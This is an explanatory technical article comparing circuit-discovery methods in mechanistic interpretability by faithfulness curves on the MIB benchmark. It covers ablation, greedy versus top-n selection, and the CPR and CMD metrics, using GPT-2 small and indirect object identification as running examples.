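# Comparing circuit-discovery methods by faithfulness across circuit sizes

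## Circuits, ablation and the faithfulness score

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in terms of the network's parts. One of its standard problems is circuit discovery, which means finding the part of a model that performs a given task, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Researchers have proposed many discovery methods, which often pick different parts. The usual test of a proposed circuit is faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when researchers disable everything outside the circuit. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which is public and compares discovery methods by faithfulness.

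### The model as a graph

The models are transformers, the architecture most language models use. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a numerical encoding of the token. Every layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and blocks take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it.

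Because each part adds to the stream, the input of any head or block is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier heads and blocks. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a computation graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge from node u to node v represents u's contribution to v's input. The last node turns the final state of the stream into logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, which the model then converts into probabilities.

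GPT-2 small, released in 2019 with 117 million parameters, is the most studied model in this literature. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 nodes, not counting input and output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for the model. Most of these edges end in attention heads, because each head has three separate inputs (query, key and value) and every node in an earlier layer has an edge to each of them.

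A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges, proposed as the part that performs a given task. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one behaviour of GPT-2 small by hand to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

### One prompt and its counterfactual

Wang and colleagues traced a behaviour called indirect object identification (IOI), which is the example used throughout. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the name that the second clause does not repeat.

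Each prompt has a counterfactual, a second prompt as close as possible to the first but without the information that determines the answer. Here the counterfactual replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", so no name occurs twice and nothing in the sentence favours Mary over John. MIB uses this kind of counterfactual for its IOI task.

To measure performance, researchers take the logit difference, m:

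m = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

The logit difference m is the logarithm of the ratio of Mary's probability to John's, so the two names are equally likely when m = 0, and each extra unit of m multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. Across 1,000 such sentences, Hanna and colleagues measured an average m of 3.80 for GPT-2 small on the original prompts and 0.03 on the counterfactual ones. On a single prompt, m = 3.80 would make Mary about 45 times as likely as John.

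### Ablation

To test a circuit, a researcher runs the model on the Mary-and-John prompt but overwrites every contribution that travels along an edge outside the circuit. This is ablation. In the version that Hanna and colleagues describe, the replacement values come from a separate run on the Sally prompt, and the input of each node v is

input of v = sum over all edges u → v of: z(u) if the edge is in the circuit, z′(u) if it is not

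where z(u) is the output of node u in the current run and z′(u) is its output on the counterfactual prompt. With every edge in the circuit, this is the full model on the original prompt. With none, it is the full model on the Sally prompt. In between, z(u) need not equal the output that u has in an undisturbed run, because some of the inputs to u may already come from the counterfactual. A circuit therefore has to work with most of the model around it carrying the wrong sentence.

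Ablation can also replace a component's output with values other than counterfactual ones, and the choice affects the result. Zero ablation, the simplest alternative, sets the output to 0. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later nodes depend on the average value of an activation as a kind of constant offset. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the average over a reference set of prompts. All ordinary IOI prompts contain a duplicated name, and averaging over them would preserve that information, so they averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. Resample ablation takes the value from another prompt drawn at random.

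Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can hurt a model. The replacement deletes information that later nodes need, and it may also insert false or incoherent information, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion measures the component's importance. Their method, optimal ablation, uses gradient descent to find the constant replacement that does the least damage on average. On IOI, for the median attention head or MLP block, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of the damage measured with the older methods therefore came from the substituted values.

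Counterfactual ablation did well in the same comparison, ranking components much as optimal ablation did (rank correlation 0.907), but it has two drawbacks. Each prompt needs a suitable partner, which is easy to construct for IOI but may be impossible for looser behaviours. The partner also resembles the original prompt, so the replacement values can leak useful information. In the example, every ablated component still carries the fact that Mary and John are the two people at the store. The test therefore measures the choice between the two names, and a circuit can pass it without containing the components that make the model produce a name at all.

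Changing one digit in the contrast prompt can change which heads appear specific to a task. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) showed this on a second standard task, where the model must complete a phrase like "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. The paper compared such prompts with two kinds of contrast prompt. When the first year in the contrast prompt ended in 01, the heads that matter for the task were about as important on the contrast prompt, presumably because finding a number above 01 still requires a comparison. When it ended in 00, the heads specific to the comparison became less important.

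MIB deals with this by fixing each prompt's partner in advance and scoring all circuits with counterfactual ablation, even those found using another kind of ablation. This makes the scores comparable, but they still depend on that one set of partners.

### The faithfulness score

A raw value of m says little by itself, since its range differs from task to task. Faithfulness, f, rescales it between two reference points:

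f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the logit difference when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, m(N) is the full model's logit difference, and m(∅) is the logit difference of the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. The score f is 0 when the circuit's logit difference equals the empty circuit's, and 1 when it equals the full model's.

Suppose the full model has m = 4.0 and the empty circuit has m = 0.5 (invented figures). The denominator is then 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5.

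| | m | f |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 3.5 / 3.5 = 1 |
| Circuit A | 3.3 | 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8 |
| Circuit B | 4.7 | 4.2 / 3.5 = 1.2 |
| Circuit C | 0.15 | −0.35 / 3.5 = −0.1 |
| Empty circuit | 0.5 | 0 / 3.5 = 0 |

Circuit A recovers 80% of the model's preference for Mary. Circuit C does slightly worse than no circuit at all. Circuit B has a stronger preference for Mary than the full model does, so its f exceeds 1 (called overshoot in later sections).

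The IOI circuit shows how overshoot can happen. Wang and colleagues found a group of Name Mover Heads that copy the right name to the output, and two other heads that lower the right name's score. They called these two Negative Name Mover Heads and speculated that these heads protect the model from large losses when it is wrong. A circuit that includes the Name Mover Heads but omits the two negative ones can have a larger m than the full model, even though the omission makes it a less accurate picture of that model.

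The direction of the subtraction in m makes no difference to f. Mueller and colleagues write it the other way round, with the counterfactual answer first, so that a model that does the task well has a negative m. Flipping the sign turns Circuit A's calculation into −2.8 / −3.5, which is still 0.8. (For IOI their definition also needs a small adjustment, because the counterfactual prompt has no correct answer. The repeated name, John, takes that place here.)

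Subtracting m(∅) matters more for some tasks than for others. On IOI, the empty circuit scores almost zero. In another task that Hanna and colleagues studied, the model names a capital's country, and the counterfactual prompt gives a different capital. GPT-2 small scores 6.12 on the original prompts and −6.72 on the counterfactual ones, where it rates the other country as more likely, so m(∅) = −6.72. A circuit with m = 0, which rates the two countries as equally likely, would get f = 6.72 / 12.84, or about 0.52. The same value of f can therefore correspond to different behaviour in two tasks.

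The ratio is also useful only if the model can do the task. Otherwise m(N) and m(∅) are close, so the denominator is near zero and small changes in m produce large changes in f. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the report on a competition that used MIB, follows the benchmark in focusing on pairs of model and task with at least 75% accuracy.

Older work used the term "faithfulness" for other formulas. Wang and colleagues measured the absolute difference between the model's performance and the circuit's. For their 26-head circuit, the difference was 0.46 against a full-model value of 3.56, and they described the circuit as having 87% of the model's performance. Their formula has no empty-circuit baseline and treats a circuit that is too strong the same as one that is too weak, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

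### How discovery methods score components

A graph with 32,491 edges has 2 to the power of 32,491 possible circuits, so no method can try them all. The methods in MIB instead score every component (an edge, a node or a single neuron) by its importance to the task, and a separate step then uses the scores to select the circuit. The methods differ in how they obtain these scores.

**Edge activation patching (EActP)** measures an edge's effect directly. It replaces the edge's value with the counterfactual value, reruns the model, and records how much m changes. This takes one run per edge for every prompt, which is feasible for GPT-2 small but not for a model with billions of parameters. The scores are exact, but only for edges removed one at a time. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Testing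 each edge alone does not reveal this kind of effect.

**Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates the same quantity for all edges at once. It multiplies the difference between an edge's original and counterfactual values by the gradient of m, the rate at which m responds to small changes at the receiving node:

score(u → v) = (z(u) − z′(u)) · ∂m / ∂(input of v)

With m as defined above, a positive score marks an edge whose removal should reduce Mary's lead. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) proposed the method in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass to score the whole graph, but the scores are rough estimates. In a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed, Rager and Conmy found that they correlated only weakly with the exact scores (R² = 0.27). MIB also includes versions of EAP that use mean or optimal ablation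 values instead of counterfactual ones.

One source of error in EAP is that the gradient measures only how m responds to small changes from the original prompt. If m is flat there, EAP gives the edge a score near zero even when a full replacement would change m a great deal. The integrated-gradients variants average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. **EAP-IG-inputs**, from Hanna and colleagues, blends the encodings of the two prompts in several proportions and runs the model on each blend; five steps are enough in practice. **EAP-IG-activations** blends the internal activations themselves. It has to do this layer by layer, so the compute it needs also grows with the depth of the model.

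**Node attribution patching (NAP)** and **NAP-IG** apply the same calculations to nodes, taking the gradient at the node's own output. In MIB, they score individual neurons, meaning single dimensions of a node's output vector.

**Information flow routes (IFR)** need only a single forward pass, without counterfactuals or gradients. The input of a node is a sum of vectors, and Ferrando and Voita treat an edge as more important the closer its vector is to that sum. The result shows what contributed to the prediction in general, including heads that are active on almost any text.

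**Uniform gradient sampling (UGS)**, from Li and Janson, learns a score between 0 and 1 for every edge, which estimates the probability that the edge belongs in the circuit. During training, it ablates many edges at once, fully or partially, and penalizes both departing from the full model's predictions and keeping too many edges. It is the only method here that accounts for combinations of edges while scoring, but it needs too much memory to run on the larger models in MIB.

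Newer proposals mostly keep this scheme but change how the score is computed. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which alters how gradients pass through the model and can replace integrated gradients with no other changes to the procedure.

### One circuit at one size

Turning scores into a circuit requires a cut-off, either a minimum score or a number of components, and f then applies only to the resulting circuit. Researchers usually choose the cut-off for convenience. Ferrando and Voita set their threshold at 0.04 for one illustration, 0.03 for their comparison with earlier circuits and 0.01 for a survey of attention heads. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the model's performance. These targets are sensible, but there is no theoretical reason to prefer them to others. Choosing the highest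 f would not solve the problem, because the full model always scores 1 and explains nothing.

The choice of circuit size can change the result of a comparison between methods. Hanna and colleagues varied the number of edges for each method. On a task about gendered pronouns, the circuits from EAP and EAP-IG were less faithful than those from exact patching, but only up to 500 edges. On subject-verb agreement, EAP produced completely unfaithful circuits until the size reached 1,000 edges, which a test at a larger size alone would have missed. Mueller and colleagues therefore proposed measuring f over a range of sizes instead of judging methods by a single circuit.

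## Building a faithfulness curve by sweeping circuit size

Discovery methods produce scores in different units, so applying the same threshold to all of them does not give a fair comparison. An EAP score estimates a change in logit difference, a UGS score is a probability, and an IFR score is a share of a node's input. Mueller and colleagues therefore fix a series of circuit sizes, build a circuit of each size from each method's scores, and measure f for every circuit. Plotting f against size gives each method's faithfulness curve, which allows methods to be compared at the same circuit size instead of the same threshold.

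The curve also shows whether a method finds circuits that are both small and faithful. Any method can reach f = 1 by keeping nearly all the edges, so a good method is one whose curve is already close to 1 at small sizes. Earlier work tested separately whether a circuit was as small as possible, which required analyzing each circuit by hand. The sweep doesn't require this, although Mueller and colleagues note that it is mainly useful for comparing methods and less so as an absolute measure.

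### The procedure

1. Score every component with the discovery method, using training prompts.
2. Set a size budget k, the largest proportion of the model's edges that the circuit may contain.
3. Select components by score until the circuit reaches the budget.
4. Run the model on test prompts and ablate everything outside the circuit.
5. Measure the logit difference and convert it to f.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with the next budget.

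MIB has ten budgets. For GPT-2 small, they allow the following numbers of edges:

| Budget k | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 32 | 64 | 162 | 324 | 649 | 1,624 | 3,249 | 6,498 | 16,245 | 32,491 |

Each budget is 2 or 2.5 times the one before, so most of the measurements fall on small circuits. The last budget, 100% of the edges, needs no measurement because that circuit is the full model, which has f = 1 by definition. Every curve therefore ends at the same point. Budgets always count edges, and a later section explains how MIB converts the size of circuits made of nodes or neurons into edges.

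MIB keeps training and test prompts separate. For IOI, it provides 10,000 training prompts and computes final scores on 1,000 hidden prompts, whose names and objects do not appear in the public data. A circuit that works only for particular names would be less faithful on the hidden prompts.

Scoring happens once, but steps 4 and 5 must be repeated for every size. When Hanna and colleagues tested models with 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters, measuring faithfulness was the slowest part of the work, and they limited it to 100 prompts per task. A finer sweep would show more detail but take proportionally longer.

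### Top-n and greedy selection

Step 3 leaves open how to turn scores into a circuit. The simplest rule, top-n selection, takes the n edges with the highest scores. It treats each edge in isolation, although an edge only has an effect as part of a path from the input to the output. This can go wrong even in a very small network, such as this invented one with two intermediate nodes, A and B:

| Edge | Score |
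|---|---|
| input → A | 0.9 |
| A → output | 0.1 |
| input → B | 0.4 |
| B → output | 0.5 |

With a budget of two edges, top-n selection keeps input → A and B → output. Node A receives the original prompt, but none of its outgoing edges are kept, and node B is connected to the output but receives only the counterfactual prompt. The network therefore behaves exactly like the empty circuit, so f = 0.

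Greedy selection builds the circuit backwards from the output. At each step it considers only edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, and adds the one with the highest score along with the node it comes from. In the example it first takes B → output and then input → B, which completes a path. If the budget allows a third edge, the only candidate is A → output, which is useless while input → A is missing. Greedy selection guarantees that every node in the circuit leads to the output, but not that every node is connected to the input.

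Hanna and colleagues used greedy selection because it gave them more faithful circuits than top-n selection. They then repeatedly removed any node left with no incoming or no outgoing edges, so a finished circuit could be smaller than its budget. They suspect that finding the best connected circuit exactly is NP-hard, which would mean no practical algorithm is guaranteed to find it on large graphs. Some later entries in the shared task used integer programming to select circuits.

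IFR requires greedy selection because its scores are normalized so that the edges into each node add up to 1. An attention head in the first layer receives only the encoded text, so its incoming edge gets the full score of 1 even if the head has nothing to do with the task. For a late node, the same total is split among many edges, so even an important one gets only part of it. Top-n selection would therefore favour edges into early nodes regardless of their importance.

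Mueller and colleagues write that they used top-n selection for simplicity and that only IFR needed the greedy version. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe the benchmark's selection as greedy, even though several of them also worked on the benchmark. The selection rule may affect the results. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they report an area under the curve of 2.49 for EAP-IG with greedy selection, while the benchmark paper reports 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. Other differences in set-up could explain part or all of this gap, but anyone reproducing a published curve needs to know the selection rule as well as the scoring method.

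### Signed and magnitude selection

Components can have negative scores, as the Negative Name Mover Heads do in the IOI circuit. Signed selection adds the components with the highest scores first and those with negative scores last, while magnitude selection starts with the components whose scores are furthest from zero.

An invented example shows how this changes the curve. Five edges have additive effects on m of +2.0, +1.5, −1.2, +0.9 and −0.2. The full model has m = 3.0 and the empty circuit has m = 0.

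| Edges in the circuit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, signed selection | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.47 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| f, magnitude selection | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.77 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

Signed selection adds the three positive edges first, and f rises to 1.47 before the negative edges lower it to 1. Magnitude selection adds the strongest negative edge third, and f moves up and down around 1.

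MIB uses both rules, one for each of its two area scores. CPR is the area under the curve, where higher is better. Circuits score well on CPR if they perform the task well, so Mueller and colleagues build them by signed selection. CMD is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, where 0 is best. Circuits score well on CMD if they behave like the full model, including its harmful components, so Mueller and colleagues build them by magnitude selection. Hanna and colleagues had chosen magnitude selection for a similar reason, since signed selection would give circuits that perform better but omit parts of the model's behaviour.

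Each method therefore has two series of circuits and two curves, so its CPR and CMD can describe very different circuits. In the benchmark, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small. The sweep is about 1 unit wide, so a CPR of 1.85 means that the curve's average height is about 1.85 and its average distance from the line f = 1 is at least 0.85. The CMD of 0.03 must come from a different curve. UGS scores are never negative, so both rules select the same edges for UGS. Its CPR of 0.97 and CMD of 0.03 on the same task are consistent with a single curve.

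*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out a drawback of selecting components by magnitude. A method that correctly identifies strong negative components will include them in its small circuits, where they lower f and worsen CMD. A complete circuit needs these components because the full model contains them, but a small circuit may include them before the positive components that outweigh them in the full model. Nikankin and colleagues describe the same problem and respond by reserving part of each budget for positive edges.

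The signs are not always reliable. Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on 10 different samples of the training data. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative score in others. On a multiple-choice task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, another of MIB's models, 6.5% did. Depending on the sample, signed selection may add such an edge early or almost last.

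### One ranking, or a new circuit for each size

All of MIB's own baselines score the components once and use the same ranking at every size. The circuits are therefore nested, so the 1% circuit contains every edge in the 0.5% circuit plus some others. Reusing the ranking saves compute, but it assumes that the best large circuit contains the best small one. If a model can do a task by two routes, the better route at 100 edges may be a poor start for a circuit of 1,000 edges, but the larger nested circuit must still include it.

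Mask methods such as UGS, which learn which edges to keep, do not have this restriction in principle, because a researcher can repeat the training with a different size penalty for each budget. According to Arad and colleagues, entrants in the shared task could upload either a separate circuit for each of the nine budgets below 100% or one file of scores, which the organizers then cut at each size.

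Researchers have also used masks to produce a single ranking. Mueller and colleagues tried six penalty strengths for UGS, kept the one that did best on validation data, and used the resulting probabilities as scores for all sizes. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) used edge pruning, which trains a mask towards a chosen sparsity. For IOI, they aimed to remove 97.5% of the edges, then derived a score for every edge from the finished mask. These rankings come from training at one trade-off between size and faithfulness, so the curve may understate how well the method could do at other sizes.

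Mask values also lack a sign, since they run from 0 (remove) to 1 (keep). Mondorf and colleagues needed signs to combine their mask with EAP scores, so they either copied the signs from an earlier EAP-IG run or computed whether strengthening each edge would help or hurt the task.

### The shapes a curve can take

A curve rises steadily when many components each contribute part of the behaviour independently. The rise usually slows as the circuit grows, because the ranking puts the largest contributions first.

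An early plateau near f = 1 means that a few edges are enough to reach nearly full faithfulness. Some of the remaining components may still matter as backups. Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, illustrate this with a toy network in which node A does half of a task and either B1 or B2 can do the other half. The circuit {A, B1} already has the full score, so adding B2 leaves the curve flat, even though B2 would take over if B1 failed. A plateau well below 1 suggests that the ranking puts something necessary for the task too low.

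Some curves stay near 0 for a long stretch and then jump, because a single missing edge can disable an otherwise good circuit. EAP's failure on subject-verb agreement, mentioned in the previous section, is an example. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP selected many attention heads without any incoming edges. At budgets of 100 and 200 edges, removing the disconnected parts left the circuits empty. EAP also gave a low score to the edge from the encoded text to the first MLP block, which is essential for this task and which the other methods ranked highly.

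Randomly chosen circuits show an extreme version of the same shape. MIB's random control has a CPR of 0.25 on IOI in GPT-2 small. Because MIB draws straight lines between measured points, this matches the area under a curve that stays at 0 up to the 50% budget and then rises to 1 at 100%. A random half of the model's edges therefore appears to recover almost none of the behaviour.

With signed selection, f typically overshoots 1 and then returns to it, as in the five-edge example. The positive components enter first, and f stays above 1 until the negative ones counteract them. Any CPR above 1 implies overshoot at some size. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20, so f must exceed 3 for at least part of the sweep.

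Dips occur when a component enters the circuit before another component that cancels it. In a second toy network by Niels and Iván, node A does the whole task, while one other node always outputs −1 and another always outputs +1, so they cancel. The circuit {A} scores 1. Adding the −1 node lowers the score to 0, and adding the +1 node restores it to 1. Magnitude selection can also cause dips by adding a strong negative component early. With only ten budgets, a dip that begins and ends between two of them does not appear in the curve.

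A circuit can have a negative f when it contains components that push towards the wrong answer but lacks the ones that normally outweigh them. If f is never negative, the area under the curve (CPR) is at least 0.25, because the last segment of the curve alone contributes that much. In MIB's results for IOI in Llama-3.1 8B, IFR has a CPR of 0.09, so its circuits must have a negative f at one or more sizes.

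### Earlier curves by Hanna and colleagues

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues plotted faithfulness against edge count for EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small, using greedy selection by magnitude. The circuits had 30 to 100 edges in steps of 10, then 200 to 1,000 in steps of 100. If none of these circuits was faithful, they continued up to 2,000 edges. Most of the sweep covered 0.1% to 3% of the model's edges, which includes only the five smallest of MIB's budgets.

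| Task | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the recipient | Exact patching quickly passes 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6 |
| Gender bias | Continue "The nurse said that" with a pronoun | EAP and EAP-IG trail exact patching up to 500 edges, but pass 0.8 |
| Greater-than | Complete a span of years | EAP-IG is about 0.1 above EAP at small sizes |
| Capital and country | Name the country of a capital | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 above EAP at every size |
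| Subject-verb agreement | Match the verb to its subject | EAP fails until 1,000 edges; the other methods do not |
| Hypernymy | Continue "diamonds, and other" with a category | EAP falls further behind as circuits grow |

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP throughout, and did so again in the two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. EAP's complete failure on subject-verb agreement did not recur in the larger models, but the tests on them left out very small circuits.

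The comparison with exact patching was less uniform. Exact patching was clearly better on IOI, but on hypernymy the best method was a variant of EAP-IG that scores edges by their effect on the model's whole output distribution instead of on the task measure. This variant reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, where EAP was only about halfway there and both versions of exact patching also fell short. Hanna and colleagues cautioned that the variant may have reached a high f by missing heads that work against the correct answer, in which case the circuit performs well but leaves out part of what the model does.

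## Two areas under one curve: CPR and CMD

Whether overshoot makes a circuit better or worse depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different aims, and they define a separate score for each.

### Two aims behind one word

Circuit discovery can aim to find only the components that help a model do a task, or every component that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it. In the IOI circuit, the Name Mover Heads qualify under both aims, but the two Negative Name Mover Heads qualify only under the second. According to Mueller and colleagues, many studies mix these aims, for example by searching for components with any effect and then using a metric that favours strong performance.

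Other papers support this. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) argues that an ideal circuit replicates the full model rather than performing as well as possible, which is the second aim. But it measures faithfulness with the ratio f, which keeps rising when a circuit outperforms the full model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses two further definitions. "Soft" faithfulness is the circuit's performance divided by the full model's, with no empty-circuit baseline, and "hard" faithfulness is whether the circuit and the model predict the same token.

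Circuit discovery may have more than two aims. *Query Circuits* (2025) uses the faithfulness of a circuit to test sufficiency (whether the circuit can do the task alone) and the faithfulness of its complement, everything outside the circuit, to test necessity (whether the task fails without the circuit). Both of MIB's scores concern sufficiency. Mueller and colleagues were wary of using the complement to check that a circuit is complete, because removing only part of a circuit is often enough to ruin performance.

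### The two scores

Write f(k) for the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the model's edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

Since k runs from 0 to 1, CPR is also the average height of the curve, and CMD is its average distance from 1. MIB estimates both from its ten circuit sizes. Some simple invented curves show how the scores behave:

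| Curve | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| f = 1 at every size | 1 | 0 |
| f = 0 at every size below the full model | 0 | 1 |
| f rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f = 2 at every size below the full model | 2 | 1 |
| f = 1.5 over the first half, 0.5 over the second | 1 | 0.5 |

CPR is higher for f = 2 than for f = 1, which suits the first aim. CMD is equally bad for f = 2 and f = 0, although the circuit with f = 2 produces too strong a preference for the right answer and the one with f = 0 has recovered nothing. In the last row, the excess in the first half offsets the shortfall in the second, so CPR is the same as for a perfect curve. CMD uses absolute values, so errors at different sizes can't cancel.

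### How the scores are linked

Let A be the area of the curve above the line f = 1 (the overshoot), and B the area between the curve and the line wherever the curve is below it (the shortfall). A curve that stayed at 1 would have a CPR of 1. Overshoot adds to this and shortfall subtracts from it, while both add to CMD:

CPR = 1 + A − B

CMD = A + B

Adding the two equations removes B:

CPR + CMD = 1 + 2A

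If the curve never exceeds 1, then A = 0 and CMD = 1 − CPR. The two scores can therefore rank methods differently only when at least one curve exceeds 1.

The CPR and CMD scores for one series of circuits determine both areas, with A = (CPR + CMD − 1) / 2 and B = (CMD + 1 − CPR) / 2. Neither area can be negative, so CMD is never smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, which gives a quick check on published results.

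Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare two curves for subject-verb agreement in the model Qwen3-1.7B. The early curve recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward. The late one stays at 0 until the circuit contains about 1% of the components and then overshoots. The last two columns follow from the equations above:

| | CPR | CMD | Overshoot A | Shortfall B |
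|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early curve | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Late curve | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The late curve scores better on both CPR and CMD. Overshoot accounts for 0.03 of its 0.07 lead in CPR, and the other 0.04 comes from its smaller shortfall, because low faithfulness at the smallest circuit sizes removes little area. Scoring better on both metrics is therefore weak evidence that a method finds good small circuits.

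### Circuit Fingerprints

*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) reports results in which the curves hardly ever exceed 1. The paper proposes scoring components without gradients or ablation, based on the hypothesis that an answer token, run through the model by itself, activates the same components that would produce it as an answer.

To find the circuit that answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the method runs each word through the model as a separate input and subtracts one final-layer activation from the other. The difference is a direction that separates the two answers. The method then runs the original and counterfactual prompts and scores each component by how far the change in its output points along this direction. To score edges, it divides the receiving component's score among the earlier components according to how much each contributes to the receiving component's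 input. The method uses only the last token position and ignores normalization layers.

Saurez and colleagues compared this method with EAP and EAP-IG-inputs on IOI, subject-verb agreement and multiple-choice questions in four models. They wanted to show that it performs comparably, not that it wins. Their results contain 33 pairs of CPR and CMD, with these sums:

| CPR + CMD | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
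| 1.00 | 21 |
| 1.01 | 8 |
| 1.04 | 3 |
| 1.50 | 1 |

(Four of the CPR values appear as 92.0, 94.0 and twice 95.0. The count reads them as percentages, so 92.0 becomes 0.92.)

Rounding can shift a sum by 0.01, so 29 of the 33 pairs are consistent with curves that have no overshoot. For these pairs, the CPR column adds no information to the CMD column, so "comparable on both metrics" is a single finding.

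If CPR and CMD sum to 1.04, the overshoot is about 0.02, which is enough to change a ranking. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the new method has a CPR of 0.98 and a CMD of 0.06, while both baselines have a CPR of 0.97 and a CMD of 0.03. The new method therefore ranks first on CPR and last on CMD. Its shortfall is about 0.04, compared with 0.03 for the baselines, so its lead in CPR comes from overshoot.

The sum of 1.50 comes from EAP-IG-inputs on IOI in OPT-1.3B, which has a CPR of 1.50 and a CMD of 0.00. One curve can't produce both scores, because a CPR of 1.50 requires a CMD of at least 0.50. Either one of the numbers is a misprint or the two scores describe different circuits.

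Saurez et al. and MIB both report a CMD of 0.03 for EAP-IG-inputs on IOI in GPT-2 small, but the CPR is 0.97 in one paper and 1.85 in the other. The most likely explanation is that Saurez et al. calculated both scores from circuits selected by magnitude, whereas MIB selects new circuits for CPR.

### Why the sums differ in MIB's tables

MIB selects circuits differently for each score, so most of its CPR and CMD pairs come from two different curves and the identity does not apply. For IOI in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. On a single curve, a CPR of 3.20 would require a CMD of at least 2.20, about three times the CMD of randomly chosen circuits (0.69). The circuits with a CMD of 0.04 must have a CPR between 0.96 and 1.04.

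The identity holds again for IFR and UGS because their scores are never negative, so both rules pick the same edges. Mueller and colleagues report 11 pairs of scores for IFR, and nine of them add up to exactly 1.00. The arithmetic pair adds up to 1.11, which implies a small overshoot. The remaining pair, for IOI in Llama-3.1 8B, adds up to 0.92 (CPR 0.09, CMD 0.83). A single curve cannot produce a sum below 1, so one of these values is probably wrong. On the hidden test prompts, the same pair is 0.11 and 0.89, which adds up to 1.00.

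The CPR and CMD of UGS on IOI sum to 1.00 and 1.01 in the two models tested. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, its CPR is 1.17 and its CMD is 0.20, which means an overshoot of nearly 0.19 and almost no shortfall. Mueller and colleagues were not surprised that UGS does worse on CPR than on CMD, because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, not to find the parts that perform best. A method that preserved the behaviour perfectly would have a CPR of 1 and would rank below many cruder methods on that metric.

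### Overshoot in Gemma-2

The CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2 is the highest in MIB's baseline results. The full model's own value, f = 1, contributes about 0.25 of this area, so the nine smaller circuits have to supply the other 2.95. Together they carry a weight of about 0.75, so their weighted average is

2.95 / 0.75 ≈ 3.9

On average, then, these circuits' logit difference in favor of the right name, measured above the empty circuit's, is almost four times the full model's. The gap is far larger as a ratio of probabilities. With invented figures of m = 4 for the full model and m = 0 for the empty circuit, Mary would be about 55 times as likely as John in the full model. In a circuit with f = 3.9, m would be 15.6, and Mary would be about 6 million times as likely as John.

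This extra confidence can hardly improve the answers. Mueller and colleagues measured how often each full model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, and all four models scored 1.00 on IOI. A CPR far above 1 on this task therefore reflects a wider margin on prompts the model already gets right.

A CPR of 3.20 is not close to any obvious limit either. Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 5.62 for EAP-IG with greedy selection on the same model and task, which is an average f of about 7.2 by the same calculation. The CMD they report is 0.066, again from circuits selected by magnitude.

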